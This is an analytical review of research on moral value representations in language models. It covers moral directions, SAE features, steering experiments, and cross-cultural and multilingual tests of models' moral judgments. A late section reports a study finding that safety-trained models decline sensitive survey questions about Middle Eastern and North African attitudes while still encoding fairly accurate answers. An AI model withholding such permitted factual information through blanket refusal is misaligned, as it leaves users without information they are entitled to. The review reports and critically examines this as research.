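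Other researchers used pairs of opposites, such as rich and poor, to define a direction and looked at where other words fell along it. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (Plisiecki, 2026) describes how they used such methods to study ideas about social class and to track stereotypes of gender and ethnicity over time. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) applied the method to the vectors that language models store for single tokens. They built 28 directions, each from ten pairs of opposites such as kind and cruel, and compared the positions of 301 words along these directions with ratings by 1,750 Americans. For Gemma 3 models, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

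Three dimensions preserved 40% to 55% of the variation across all 28 scales. They resembled good versus bad, strong versus weak and active versus passive, which psychologists have also found in people's ratings in many countries. Moving a word along one scale's direction also changed its associations on other scales, especially those with more similar directions. For example, when Kozlowski and colleagues moved "winter" toward "beautiful", the model also associated it more with kindness.

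Much of a direction for a moral value is therefore probably just the general distinction between good and bad. People agree about this distinction across languages more than they agree about most meanings, so it could look like a shared moral core without containing anything specific to morality. Activations are also harder to interpret than word vectors. According to Plisiecki, they mix meaning with grammar, punctuation and word frequency, and the mixture changes from layer to layer.

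### Five directions from one-sentence scenes

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to break moral directions into their components in seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, each before and after post-training (14 models in total). The directions represented the five concerns in Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

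Yu and colleagues started with a standard set of one-sentence scenes, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more scenes in the same style, and human experts checked them, until there were over 200 for each concern. The researchers also used about as many scenes in which someone breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral. They built the care direction by contrasting the care scenes with these convention scenes.

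This contrast removes what cruelty and bad manners have in common, so the direction should not simply mark that people disapprove of an act. But it depends on a boundary between immoral and merely unconventional acts, which societies draw in different places. For example, Barrett and colleagues included eating a forbidden food among the wrongs in the stories they told in ten societies.

The fairness direction also can't show whether a model's answers favour equality or proportionality. Yu and colleagues treat fairness as a single concern, and they average questions about the two ideas when they measure the direction's effect on answers. The German children who divided treats by merit and the Hai||om children who split them almost evenly differed on this point.

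To test the directions on text not written for the study, the researchers used Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. If the care direction is related to care, posts labelled "care" should score higher on it than non-moral posts.

They did in all seven models before post-training, and so did the posts for the other four concerns. Yu and colleagues conclude that models acquire moral structure from raw text and that post-training only rearranges it. After post-training, for example, care stood out more in Llama 3.1 8B, while all five concerns stood out less in Qwen2.5 7B.

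However, the separation was weak. The directions detected authority best, with a median AUROC of 0.61 across the seven models, where guessing would give 0.5. For loyalty, the median was 0.56. Even these figures come from the best layer for each model and concern. In Llama 3.1 8B before post-training, the labelled posts scored lower than the non-moral ones in a third of the layers.

The directions contain information about what people on Reddit call moral, but they lack most of what makes a person label a post "loyalty."

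### Features close to care and fairness

Yu and colleagues then looked for SAE features that point in nearly the same direction as each moral concern in the four models for which suitable SAEs were available. At every fourth layer, they kept the ten features with the highest cosine similarity to each moral direction.

To name the features, the researchers ran 50,000 web pages through the models and had GPT-5.1 describe the passages on which each feature was most active. GPT-5.1 assigned a feature to a moral concern only if the passages clearly supported the match. Three psychologists and two computer scientists checked the assignments and corrected about 8% of them.

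The table lists some of the features grouped under care and all four grouped under fairness. The last column is a judgment based on the published labels and example passages.

| Concern | What the feature responds to | Example passage | General or local? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Large-scale suffering and atrocities | The Holocaust | General |
| Care | Empathy and compassion | A definition of compassion | General |
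| Care | Babies and early childhood | Development before the age of six | General |
| Care | Bullying, coercion and abuse | Policies against bullying at school and work | General, though the policies are modern |
| Care | Collective tragedies | Gun violence in schools | General, with an American example |
| Care | Low-calorie, nutritious food | Diets for losing weight | Local to places with plenty of food |
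| Fairness | Laws and institutional decisions | The Supreme Court and Congress | Courts are widespread, but the example is American |
| Fairness | The duties of businesses | Labour rights and corruption | Local to modern commerce |
| Fairness | The strength of evidence in studies | Screening adults for obesity | Local to modern medicine, and hardly about fairness |
| Fairness | Positive and negative attitudes to life | Selfish people get what they deserve | General |

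Most of the care features concern what people almost anywhere would recognise as harm or protection from harm. This fits the idea that care has a shared core, although the diet feature would be a strange part of the concept where food is scarce.

By contrast, only four of the nearly 70 features are about fairness, and none of them is about dividing something between people, as in the ultimatum games and the children's treats. The four are mostly about institutions. This may help to explain why Yu and colleagues also found that fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, though Moral Foundations Theory groups it with care. They suggest that this reflects training that rewards compliance. But six of the seven models that had not yet had any post-training showed the same pattern, so it must come largely from the text the models were trained on. People who write about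 fairness online may write more about courts and rules than about sharing.

The features most likely to reflect a cultural stereotype are listed under sanctity. In Llama 3.1 8B before post-training, one feature responds to text on Christian moral education for children, such as a passage about teaching them the Bible. In the post-trained version, another responds to praise of pious women, such as a medieval saint. None of the published sanctity features concerns Hindu, Muslim or Buddhist practice.

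But these examples come from a sample of English web pages, which mention the US Supreme Court far more often than councils of Samburu elders. If a feature responds to any authoritative body settling a dispute, many of its strongest examples will therefore be about the Court and almost none about the elders. The feature would look American even if it responded equally strongly to both. One could check this by writing passages about elders, village councils and religious courts, and measuring how active the feature is on each.

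The lists have other weaknesses. They give the concern that GPT-5.1 chose for each feature after reading the passages, but not which of the five directions the feature was close to. A feature listed under care could therefore have come from the search for loyalty. No feature was confidently assigned to loyalty, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the small sample of web pages. Their discussion gives one feature as an example of emotional distress, but their table lists it as organisational management. Two feature numbers appear for both versions of Llama 3.1 8B with different labels. The two versions have separate SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer, so this overlap would be extremely unlikely by chance, and at least one list probably contains a mistake.

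Ten recognisable features can leave most of a direction unexplained. If they are at right angles to each other and each has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction, together they account for $10 \times 0.2^2 = 40\%$ of its squared length. With cosines of 0.1, they account for only 10%. The unexplained part could be more universal or more parochial than the part these features explain.

### Pushing on the parts

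Yu and colleagues tested whether moral directions affect a model's answers, since a feature could be close to one and still have no effect. They added each direction to the activations while the model answered a questionnaire on moral concerns. They limited the amount added to 20% of the activations' usual size, which barely affected general knowledge in the 11 models they checked. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for the matching concern rose and fell almost in proportion to the amount added.

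They then replaced the full direction with the sum of its ten closest features, which had a larger effect than the full direction in 17 of 20 combinations. This shows that the ten features together can change the model's answers, which their similarity to the direction could not show by itself. But because the experiment used all ten at once, we can't tell from it whether a particular feature, such as Bible teaching, contributed anything. Leaving out one feature at a time would help test this.

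Pushing models along a direction from authority towards care also changed their answers to a different questionnaire about values, and 76% of the changes went the way psychologists would predict. For instance, care for others should become more important and tradition less so. The models should also have described their politics as more liberal, but only four of the 14 did. This might be because post-training discourages models from stating political views, or because the direction captures the vocabulary of moral questionnaires better than it captures a moral outlook.

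### What six moral directions share

Reblitz-Richardson's *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* is about how moral directions relate to each other. It ran its main experiments on two small models and repeated several of the experiments on a model with seven billion parameters. It added liberty to the five concerns and trained a linear probe for each concern on 32 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence involved the concern and the other was neutral but similar in length, grammar and topic. Each concern's direction is its probe's weights, scaled to length 1.

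At the layers where the directions were stable, the average cosine similarity between two of them was about 0.26. To see what this means, suppose that every pair had exactly the same cosine $c$. One could then write each direction as

$$w_i = \sqrt{c}\,u + \sqrt{1-c}\,e_i$$

where $u$ is common to all six, and the $e_i$ are at right angles to $u$ and to each other. With $c = 0.26$, the common part accounts for 26% of each direction's squared length, and the other 74% is specific to that concern. Reblitz-Richardson built six directions in the same way for non-moral concepts, such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment. Their average cosine was 0.013, so they had almost nothing in common.

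The common part is shared across moral values such as care and loyalty, not across countries such as Germany and Ghana. It might reflect emotion rather than morality, since sentences about wrongdoing tend to be upsetting and sentences about the past tense are not. Sentiment was one of the six non-moral concepts, but one emotional concept cannot make all six similar to each other. A better comparison would use several kinds of emotional events in which nobody does anything wrong, such as earthquakes, illnesses and reunions. Reblitz-Richardson describes this kind of comparison as the main one still missing.

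The published cosines agree with Yu and colleagues' results in two respects. Loyalty and authority are close together, and fairness is closer to authority (0.29 at the layer reported in most detail) than to care (0.26). This agreement is more convincing than either result alone because the two studies used different models and mostly different texts. They agree less about sanctity, which Yu and colleagues found isolated from the other concerns in most models, while Reblitz-Richardson reports that it often clusters with care. But in the three layers whose full cosines are published, sanctity is never the concern closest to care, so the clustering doesn't seem to reflect a particular similarity between the two.

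Neither study found that models reproduce the theory's division between values that protect individuals (care and fairness) and values that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Yu and colleagues point out that this division is not stable across human societies either. A model that reproduced it perfectly might only have learned how people in WEIRD societies answer the questionnaire. But failing to reproduce it doesn't show that a model is less Western, because the failure could instead reflect which topics appear together in English text.

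### How much of a dilemma its two values explain

Societies differ most when two things they value conflict, so it matters whether a model represents a conflict as a combination of the values involved. One of Reblitz-Richardson's 300 invented dilemmas sets care against authority by having a nurse give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. Each of the 15 possible pairs of concerns had 20 dilemmas and its own probe and direction.

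The subspace score measures how much of a dilemma direction lies in the plane defined by its two component directions. If $w_D$ is the dilemma direction and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions for its two values, the score is

$$S = \left\lVert \mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{span}(w_A,\,w_B)}\, w_D \right\rVert^2$$

A score of 1 means that the two values account for the dilemma direction completely, and a score of 0 means that they account for none of it. Let $a$ and $b$ be the dilemma direction's cosines with the two values, and $c$ the cosine between the values themselves. Then

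$$S = a^2 + \frac{(b - ac)^2}{1 - c^2}$$

In the model, the cosine between care and authority is about 0.19. Suppose, as an invented example, that the nurse's dilemma has a cosine of 0.3 with care and 0.2 with authority. Care accounts for $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Part of the resemblance to authority comes from what authority shares with care, which the calculation has already counted, so authority adds only

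$$\frac{(0.2 - 0.3 \times 0.19)^2}{1 - 0.19^2} \approx 0.02$$

The score is 0.11, so about 89% of the dilemma direction lies outside the plane.

The real scores were similar, averaging 0.118 at the best layer for each pair. All the moral directions have something in common, so a random direction, which would score about 0.001, is too easy a comparison. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also scored each dilemma against pairs of values not involved in it, such as loyalty and sanctity for the nurse. These averaged 0.044, so the right pair scored 2.7 times as high as the wrong ones. Choosing the best layer inflates this ratio, which falls to 2.3 (0.091 against 0.039) when the scores are averaged over all layers.

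The two values therefore account for part of the dilemma's representation, and they contribute about equally. Reblitz-Richardson argues that the remaining 88% or so represents the conflict itself, with the model holding both moral claims in tension before it reaches a judgment. Writing style and noise are more ordinary explanations. The dilemmas were short narratives while the sentences about single values were plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson found that this difference in style was enough to separate the two kinds of direction. With only 16 training pairs for each dilemma probe, some of the remainder must also be noise. Treating it as moral tension would first require comparing the score with the same score for stories that combine two unrelated non-moral concepts.

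The score also doesn't measure which side should win. Two models could represent the nurse's dilemma with identical scores and still disagree about whether to side with the patient or the hospital. The two components were nearly equally balanced for almost every pair, so a society's characteristic answer would have to be somewhere other than in that balance.

### Two directions for the same value

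Both studies depend heavily on the texts that define a value, all of which were in English. Claude wrote the sentences and dilemmas in Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, and GPT-5 mini wrote most of the scenes that Yu and colleagues used. In a survey, 39 people (mainly doctoral students in psychology and computer science) rated the machine-written scenes about as wrong as the originals. This is reassuring about the scenes' quality, but students at a university are poor judges of whether the scenes would seem wrong, or even make sense, to people elsewhere.

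The directions depend heavily on the texts used to build them. As a check, Reblitz-Richardson built each direction a second time, using five of the original psychologists' scenes per concern instead of Claude's sentences. The two care directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.19, and the two authority directions 0.07. Directions for different concerns had an average cosine similarity of 0.41 when they were built from the same set of sentences with the same method, though this was measured at a different layer. A care direction built from Claude's sentences therefore seems to resemble a fairness direction built from Claude's sentences more than it resembles the care direction built from the psychologists' scenes.

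Reblitz-Richardson sees the agreement as encouraging because it was positive for every concern, and five scenes are too few for a precise direction. But agreement this low would be a serious problem for anyone comparing cultures. Directions from two sets of English texts about the same concern can have a cosine as low as 0.19, so finding that value between a Kenyan and a German direction for care would not show that the two cultures have very different concepts.

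### Why having parts is not enough

The bundle hypothesis is about where the parts of a concept come from, not whether it has any. Every direction has parts in a purely mathematical sense, because one can always write it as a sum of other directions. The features that Yu and colleagues found in the Llama models are more meaningful than an arbitrary sum, since they were much closer to the moral directions than one would expect for a random direction. But a concept that everyone shares could divide into meaningful features just as readily. Cruelty, for example, involves suffering, intention and a victim, and finding a feature for each would not show that the concept is specific to one culture.

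Nor do the parts reveal which of them are local. In an invented example, let $s$, $g$ and $k$ be three features at right angles to each other. A fairness direction built from German texts is

$$v_G = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,g$$

and one built from Kenyan texts is

$$v_K = 0.8\,s + 0.6\,k$$

The German direction has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 with the features $s$ and $g$, but these numbers alone don't show that $s$ is shared and $g$ is German. Seeing this requires the Kenyan direction, which also contains $s$. The cosine between the two directions is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Whether that is low depends on how similar two German directions built from different texts would be.

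Even this comparison could mislead. The feature $s$ might respond to a quirk of the test materials, such as sentences that start with "You see". And if the SAE was trained mainly on English text, it might have no feature for the Kenyan idea $k$. The idea would then be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and the Kenyan concept would look like a weaker version of the German one.

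### The missing comparison

No study seems to have built directions for the same moral value from texts by people in several cultures and then compared the directions' features. The closest is probably *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which covered seven concepts, including fairness and harmfulness, in 16 languages and three older model families.

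Xu and colleagues built each direction from pairs of texts, such as a request for a breakfast recipe and a request for bomb-making instructions. When tested on new pairs, even the smallest model's directions ranked at least 65% correctly in every language in its training data. But the non-English texts were all Google translations of English ones and kept the original labels. A fairness direction in Swahili therefore represented an English speaker's judgments expressed in Swahili. The fairness texts also came from a dataset about social stereotypes, so the direction probably has little to do with other questions of fairness, such as how to divide a catch of fish.

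Because the content was the same in every language, differences between the directions mostly reflect how the models handle each language. In BLOOMZ, which was trained on a fairly balanced mixture of languages, the directions for the four languages with the least training text differed most from the others. In Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, the English directions differed most. Once Xu and colleagues accounted for the amount of training text, the directions were more similar for related languages, and geographical distance mattered less. They acknowledge that cultures may interpret the same value differently, and leave this for later research. They suggest looking at where an English direction makes mistakes in another language, which would work only if speakers of that language had supplied the right answers.

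Another approach compares what models write instead of using directions. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, trained a network called UniVaR on eight models' answers to questions involving values, then used it to map 15 models across 25 languages and cultures. UniVaR turns answers into points in a space with many dimensions. It learns these dimensions from the answers instead of taking them from a theory, so it could capture values that Moral Foundations Theory leaves out. But nobody can tell what a dimension means, or say which parts of two cultures' values overlap. The map also appears to be coarse. When *CALM* (2026) tested UniVaR on identifying values in four benchmarks, UniVaR was right between 16% and 22% of the time.

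*One Model, Many Morals* did include judgments that people had made in their own languages. Changing the language changed models' verdicts, but their written reasoning stayed much the same and was mainly utilitarian in five of the six languages. The values that seemed to drive the verdicts in each language rarely matched those of its speakers. This suggests that models apply the same moral ideas in every language and reach different answers for other reasons, which counts against the culture-indexed hypothesis. But written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what happens inside a model, so this result does not replace a comparison of activations.

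For the emotional meaning of words, Sikora and colleagues have already worked out much of the statistics such a comparison would need. They measured the cosine between an English direction and a Polish one. They also pooled the rated words from both languages, divided them at random into groups of the original sizes, and built a direction from each group. Repeating this many times shows how similar two directions are when they differ only in the choice of words. If the English and Polish directions are less similar than nearly all of the random pairs, chance is not a good explanation. The gap could still come from a difference in the kinds of words on the two lists rather than a difference in meaning.

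To apply this to fairness, researchers would ask people in Nairobi, Delhi and Leeds to describe fair and unfair ways of dividing things, and ask others in each city to label the descriptions. If everybody wrote in English, differences in grammar between languages could not explain the results, but the sample would leave out people who don't write English. The descriptions would also have to cover similar situations. Otherwise, the directions might differ only because writers in one city mentioned landlords and writers in another mentioned brothers.

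## Does a model's sense of right and wrong fit other cultures' norms?

A direction built from only one culture's moral judgments can still be useful when tested against other cultures' norms. If a model judges everyone by English speakers' ideas of right and wrong, a direction built from those ideas should predict which foreign customs the model rejects. Ramezani and Xu (2025) tested this in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models* on six Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, each before and after instruction tuning (the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions).

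Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, describes earlier work in which Schramowski and colleagues found a moral direction in models such as BERT and GPT, and Hämmerl and colleagues then applied the method to models trained on several languages. Ramezani and Xu add the question of whether such a direction explains the mistakes models make about particular cultures.

### Customs from 75 countries

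Ramezani and Xu built their ethics direction from ETHICS, a dataset of short first-person accounts that people in the United States, Canada and Britain labelled as right or wrong. One account describes holding a car wash to raise money for a school event, and another describes suffocating three children. The researchers trained a linear probe on 6,658 of these accounts and used its weights $\theta$ as the direction. In the instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 13B, the probe classified 81% of new accounts correctly.

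The customs came from NORMAD, a set of 1,818 short scenes covering etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Emily brings her friend Nadia flowers and presents them with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. The model answers yes or no to whether the behaviour is socially acceptable. For each scene $s$, Ramezani and Xu measured how well it fits the ethics direction, using the cosine between $\theta$ and the model's activation at the end of the prompt. They also measured how strongly the model leans towards the wrong answer:

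$$\log\frac{P(\text{no}\mid s)}{P(\text{yes}\mid s)} \ \text{ if the custom is acceptable}, \qquad \log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid s)}{P(\text{no}\mid s)} \ \text{ if it is not}$$

In the instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 13B, the correlation between how well a custom fit the direction and whether the model answered wrongly was -0.545 among the 943 acceptable customs and 0.588 among the 875 unacceptable ones. The model therefore tended to reject acceptable customs that fit badly and to approve unacceptable ones that fit well.

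The table gives the first of these correlations for all 12 models, along with their F1 scores on the customs. F1 combines the share of acceptable customs that a model approves with the share of its approvals that are correct.

| Model | Correlation before tuning | Correlation after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B | -0.302 | -0.545 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | -0.295 | -0.286 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
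| LLaMA-3.1 8B | -0.397 | -0.635 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | -0.498 | -0.696 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.045 | -0.274 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-2 2B | -0.095 | 0.024 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The Gemma models are the exception, with weak correlations or none. This may be because their ethics directions are poor. The probes classified only 60% to 68% of the ETHICS accounts correctly in these models, compared with about 50% for always choosing the more common label. The weak correlations therefore don't show that Gemma judges foreign customs more fairly.

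The correlation grew clearly stronger after instruction tuning in four of the six models. Ramezani and Xu suggest that the tuning strengthened the models' ethical principles and made them judge customs more rigidly. But three of those four models also became better at judging the customs, including LLaMA-3.1 8B, whose F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.81. Only Mistral became worse. A stronger correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model fits other cultures' norms less well.

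### What the correlations measure

The two correlations for LLaMA-2 13B are less independent than they look. Let $r(s)$ be the model's leaning towards "yes":

$$r(s) = \log\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid s)}{P(\text{no}\mid s)}$$

The measure of wrong answers is $-r$ for acceptable customs and $r$ for unacceptable ones, so the correlation between fit and $r$ is 0.545 in one group and 0.588 in the other. The better a custom fits the ethics direction, the more the model approves of it, and this correlation is about equally strong for acceptable and unacceptable customs. We would see the same result if the direction only encoded the model's upcoming verdict.

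NORMAD's scenes also don't name the country. In one, John borrows his friend's phone charger without asking, which is acceptable in the country the scene is about. A model that calls this rude hasn't made a mistake about that country, because nothing in the question identifies it. So the test measures the model's default standard of good behaviour more than its knowledge of cultures.

That default does seem closer to some regions' norms than to others'. Among customs that are acceptable where they come from, those from North America, Europe and Central Asia fit the ethics direction best, and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa fit it worst. Customs from rich countries also fit better than customs from poor ones. This is better evidence of a Western standard than the correlations are. However, the analysis's more than 11,000 data points are the same 943 customs counted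 once for each model, and customs from different regions may differ in topic as well as in values.

A second test does name the country. It uses 1,227 multiple-choice questions from the CulturalBench dataset. One is about whether people in Poland smile a lot when they meet. The correct answer is that they nod politely but avoid prolonged eye contact, and one wrong answer is that they smile warmly. When the instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 13B chose a wrong answer, that answer fit the ethics direction better than the correct one by about half a standard deviation. The difference was smaller in four of the other five tuned models (0.13 to 0.26 standard deviations) and absent in the fifth. Some models therefore seem to favor answers that English speakers would approve of, even when the question names the country, though they may just favor friendlier answers.

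Ramezani and Xu then added the ethics direction to LLaMA-2 13B's activations while it judged the NORMAD scenes. The model rejected fewer acceptable customs and its F1 rose, but it also approved of more unacceptable ones. In LLaMA-2 7B, F1 rose by 20%. This shows that the direction affects verdicts. It doesn't show that a better fit with the direction helps a model understand other cultures, because a model that approved of everything would score

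$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 943}{2 \times 943 + 875} \approx 0.68$$

LLaMA-2 7B started well below this, so it could have gained that much just by saying yes more often.

### Western by construction

The main objection to the study is that its direction would be Western whatever the model had learned, because all the labels came from English speakers. A bad fit with a Lebanese custom might only show that Americans and Lebanese people disagree. Ramezani and Xu accept that the direction is culturally specific and say that this is central to their investigation, since developers commonly align and evaluate models with such data. This is a reasonable defence of the study as a test of common practice, but it doesn't establish that the model's own concept of right and wrong is Western.

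They also found the direction in two other ways. One was the difference between the average activations for right and wrong accounts, which uses the same labels and separated the accounts less well. The other was to search for a vector that changes the model's answers, by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\Big[\log P\big(\text{right}\mid h(s)+\theta\big) + \log P\big(\text{wrong}\mid h(s)-\theta\big)\Big]$$

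over the accounts $S$, with penalties that keep the vector small and the rest of the model's output unchanged. This vector gave similar results in the three models they tried, including correlations of -0.637 and 0.467 in LLaMA-2 13B.

As written, this formula doesn't use the labels. The vector has to make the model output "right" for every account when added and "wrong" when subtracted. This partly answers the objection, because the labels can't have made the vector Western. But the result is just a direction for calling things right, so it's not surprising that a model gives more approving answers about customs that lie closer to it.

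Repeating the analysis with labelled scenes from moral psychology doesn't help either, because those scenes also came from English-speaking countries. With these scenes, the correlation for acceptable customs was even stronger in LLaMA-3.1 8B (-0.736) but much weaker in Mistral (-0.241).

One control the study needed was a comparison with non-moral judgments. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, made such a comparison in 14 models. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one phrase is better than the other by a standard of morality, manners, prudence, taste or evidence. Then they looked for the attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) that carry each model's preference for the better phrase.

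The heads that mattered for moral judgments accounted for the same share of the effect on the other kinds of judgment. Removing them also reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for randomly chosen heads. A single direction shifted judgments of every kind, even about situations in which nobody does anything wrong. When asked which standard was at stake, the models matched the human annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, but this information had only a small effect on their moral verdicts. Ramezani and Xu's ethics direction may therefore mostly represent general approval, and a foreign way of giving flowers could fit it badly without conflicting with anything the model represents about morality.

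The other missing control is a set of directions built from other cultures' labels. Researchers could ask people in India, Lebanon and the United States to label the same accounts, build a direction from each set of labels, and check which direction best predicts the model's verdicts on customs from all three countries. Under the bundle hypothesis, the American direction should predict best for all three, even when the question names India. Under the culture-indexed hypothesis, the Indian direction should predict better when the question names India. If there is a shared core, the three directions should predict about equally well on the cases it covers. Ramezani and Xu suggest building such directions, but had too little labelled data from other cultures to build them. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* also proposes comparing models trained mainly on different languages,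 to see which moral sensitivities appear in all of them.

### The same dilemmas in six languages

Ramezani and Xu asked all their questions in English. *One Model, Many Morals* compares the verdicts that 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, give in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Some dilemmas came from English speakers and some from Chinese speakers, and these were translated into the other languages. In the most useful set, speakers of each language supplied and judged 194 dilemmas, so a model does well if it agrees with the local majority.

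On this set, the models scored an F1 of 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. We would expect this order if the models applied English speakers' judgments everywhere, but also if they understood Hindi less well. A model that always gives the same answer has an average F1 of 0.33 when each of two answers is right equally often. The Hindi score is so close to this that it looks more like a failure to do the task than a Western view of Indian dilemmas. In the Qwen3.5 family, scores also rose most with model size in Arabic and Hindi, which suggests that language ability is part of the explanation.

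In one published example, someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overwork. The same model called this a valid excuse in four languages but rejected it in Arabic, on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train people effectively and there was no point in continuing. The Arabic answer comes from a misreading of the question and has little to do with Arab values.

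On the Chinese dilemmas, where English has no built-in advantage, the models did best in Russian, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind. But the Russian score was only 0.51, about what one would expect from guessing on a balanced yes-or-no test, so the order of the languages means very little.

The evidence that models' written reasons vary much less between languages than their verdicts comes from a single model, Qwen3.5-27B, and a second model classified its reasons. Many of the prompts also named a moral theory. For instance, one Hindi prompt told the model that it was an expert in utilitarian ethics. Reasons that sound utilitarian in most languages may therefore partly reflect the instructions.

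In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) found that the language a model reasons in affects its moral judgments more than the language of the dilemma. They used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 stories adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Nine models judged the stories in all four combinations of English and Chinese for the story and the reasoning. Switching the reasoning language changed the share of storytellers the models condemned by 7.2 percentage points, while switching the story language changed it by 3.5.

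In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. This looks like a switch from one culture's values to another's, which would favour the culture-indexed hypothesis. The instruction to reason in Chinese could encourage such a switch, partly by telling the model that it was a native Chinese speaker.

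Reasoning in Chinese changes the models' verdicts, but it doesn't seem to bring out Chinese values. It didn't bring the verdicts on Chinese stories noticeably closer to the Chinese labels. The storyteller is labeled as in the wrong in half of those stories, but the models gave that verdict only about 30% of the time on average. When both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, most models gave it even less often.

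### Looking for the verdicts in the training text

If models had copied their moral judgments from particular websites, we could find out whose judgments they were. *One Model, Many Morals* describes such a search for OLMo-2-32B, a mainly English model whose training text is public. The researchers looked for exact matches between the training text and more than 26,000 of the model's English answers and about 7,000 in the other five languages.

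Only about 3% of the English text matched, with similar figures in other languages. Of the matching words, 86% were in the model's step-by-step reasoning and about 1% in its decisions. Correct answers contained no more copied text than incorrect ones. The researchers conclude that the model generalises from many sources instead of reproducing judgments it has seen.

This is probably true, but the search is weak evidence for it. Exact matching can't detect opinions that a model has absorbed and rephrased, which is how a model would most likely learn a culture's view of fairness. Many matches come from the wording of the question or the required answer format. The researchers also capped the density of matches at 5%, which may have kept the figure low.

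The sources of the matching text are more informative than the amount of copying. About 97% of the web pages that matched English answers were in English, and 89% of those that matched Chinese answers were in Chinese. For Chinese, Hindi and Russian, most pages also came from the corresponding cultural region. The model therefore had local writing to learn from in these languages, at least for the phrases it used. It may not have learned local values from that writing, since a Russian page can contain an ordinary Russian phrase without expressing any moral view.

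### Misrepresenting a culture and withholding its values

These studies all count a model's verdict as right or wrong, but a model can also decline to answer, even when it has information about what people in a country think. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tried to separate wrong verdicts from refusals in 26 models. They used 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, with 1.53 million answers from people in 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They paid special attention to 29 questions on topics that safety training often targets, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and women's rights.

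For an answer $\hat{y}$ on a scale from $y_{\min}$ to $y_{\max}$, accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - \bar{y}|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average answer of people in that country. When a model declined to answer, Zahraei and colleagues took the probabilities it had given to the possible answers at the first token of its reply, and used their average as $\hat{y}$.

On the 29 sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld were slightly more accurate (0.718) than those they gave freely (0.690). Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training often blocks an accurate picture of a country's values instead of erasing it. Intervening on the models' tendency to refuse also changed whether they answered, which supports the idea that refusal holds back some answers.

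The gap is very small, however, at less than a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of it could arise because models often refuse questions whose answers are easy to guess, such as whether terrorism is justifiable, which Egyptians rated 1.1 out of 10 on average. Comparing withheld and given answers to the same question removes this problem, and the gap is then 0.025. When Zahraei and colleagues widened the set to 222 sensitive questions, the gap in average accuracy disappeared, though the withheld probabilities still matched the full spread of people's answers slightly better.

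The measurement is also sensitive to format. In one model, reversing the order of the answer labels changed a question's accuracy by 0.147 on average, about six times the gap. Some of those changes cancelled out, but average accuracy still moved by 0.07. Replies mistaken for refusals don't explain the gap. About a quarter of the supposed refusals that people checked did contain an answer, but the gap grew slightly, to 0.030, when the researchers left out replies of this kind.

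Even an accurate withheld answer may reflect little knowledge of a particular country. When models declined to answer for a country, their probabilities favoured its majority answer only slightly more than the majority answers of other countries. A rough picture of the whole region could produce this result, and applying that picture to Tunisia or Iran would be stereotyping.

Zahraei and colleagues sort the 29 questions into 11 where models mainly withhold a reasonably accurate answer, 9 where they answer readily but wrongly, and 9 where they do well. Most of the questions that models get wrong are about gender equality. The table gives averages by topic for the instruction-tuned models.

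| Topic | Questions | Declined | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality and related topics | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |

The two problems need different solutions. Better data about the region could correct a model's errors about what people there think of women's work, but wouldn't make the model more likely to state a view that its training discourages. On homosexuality, though, models seem to have both problems. Zahraei and colleagues describe answers on that topic as reasonably accurate, but their average accuracy is the same as for gender equality.

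The accuracy score also ignores the direction of the error. A model that overestimates support for women's equality in Jordan gets the same score as one that underestimates it by the same amount. The first might be applying Western values to Jordanians, while the second might be applying a stereotype about them. The averages can't show which error is more common.

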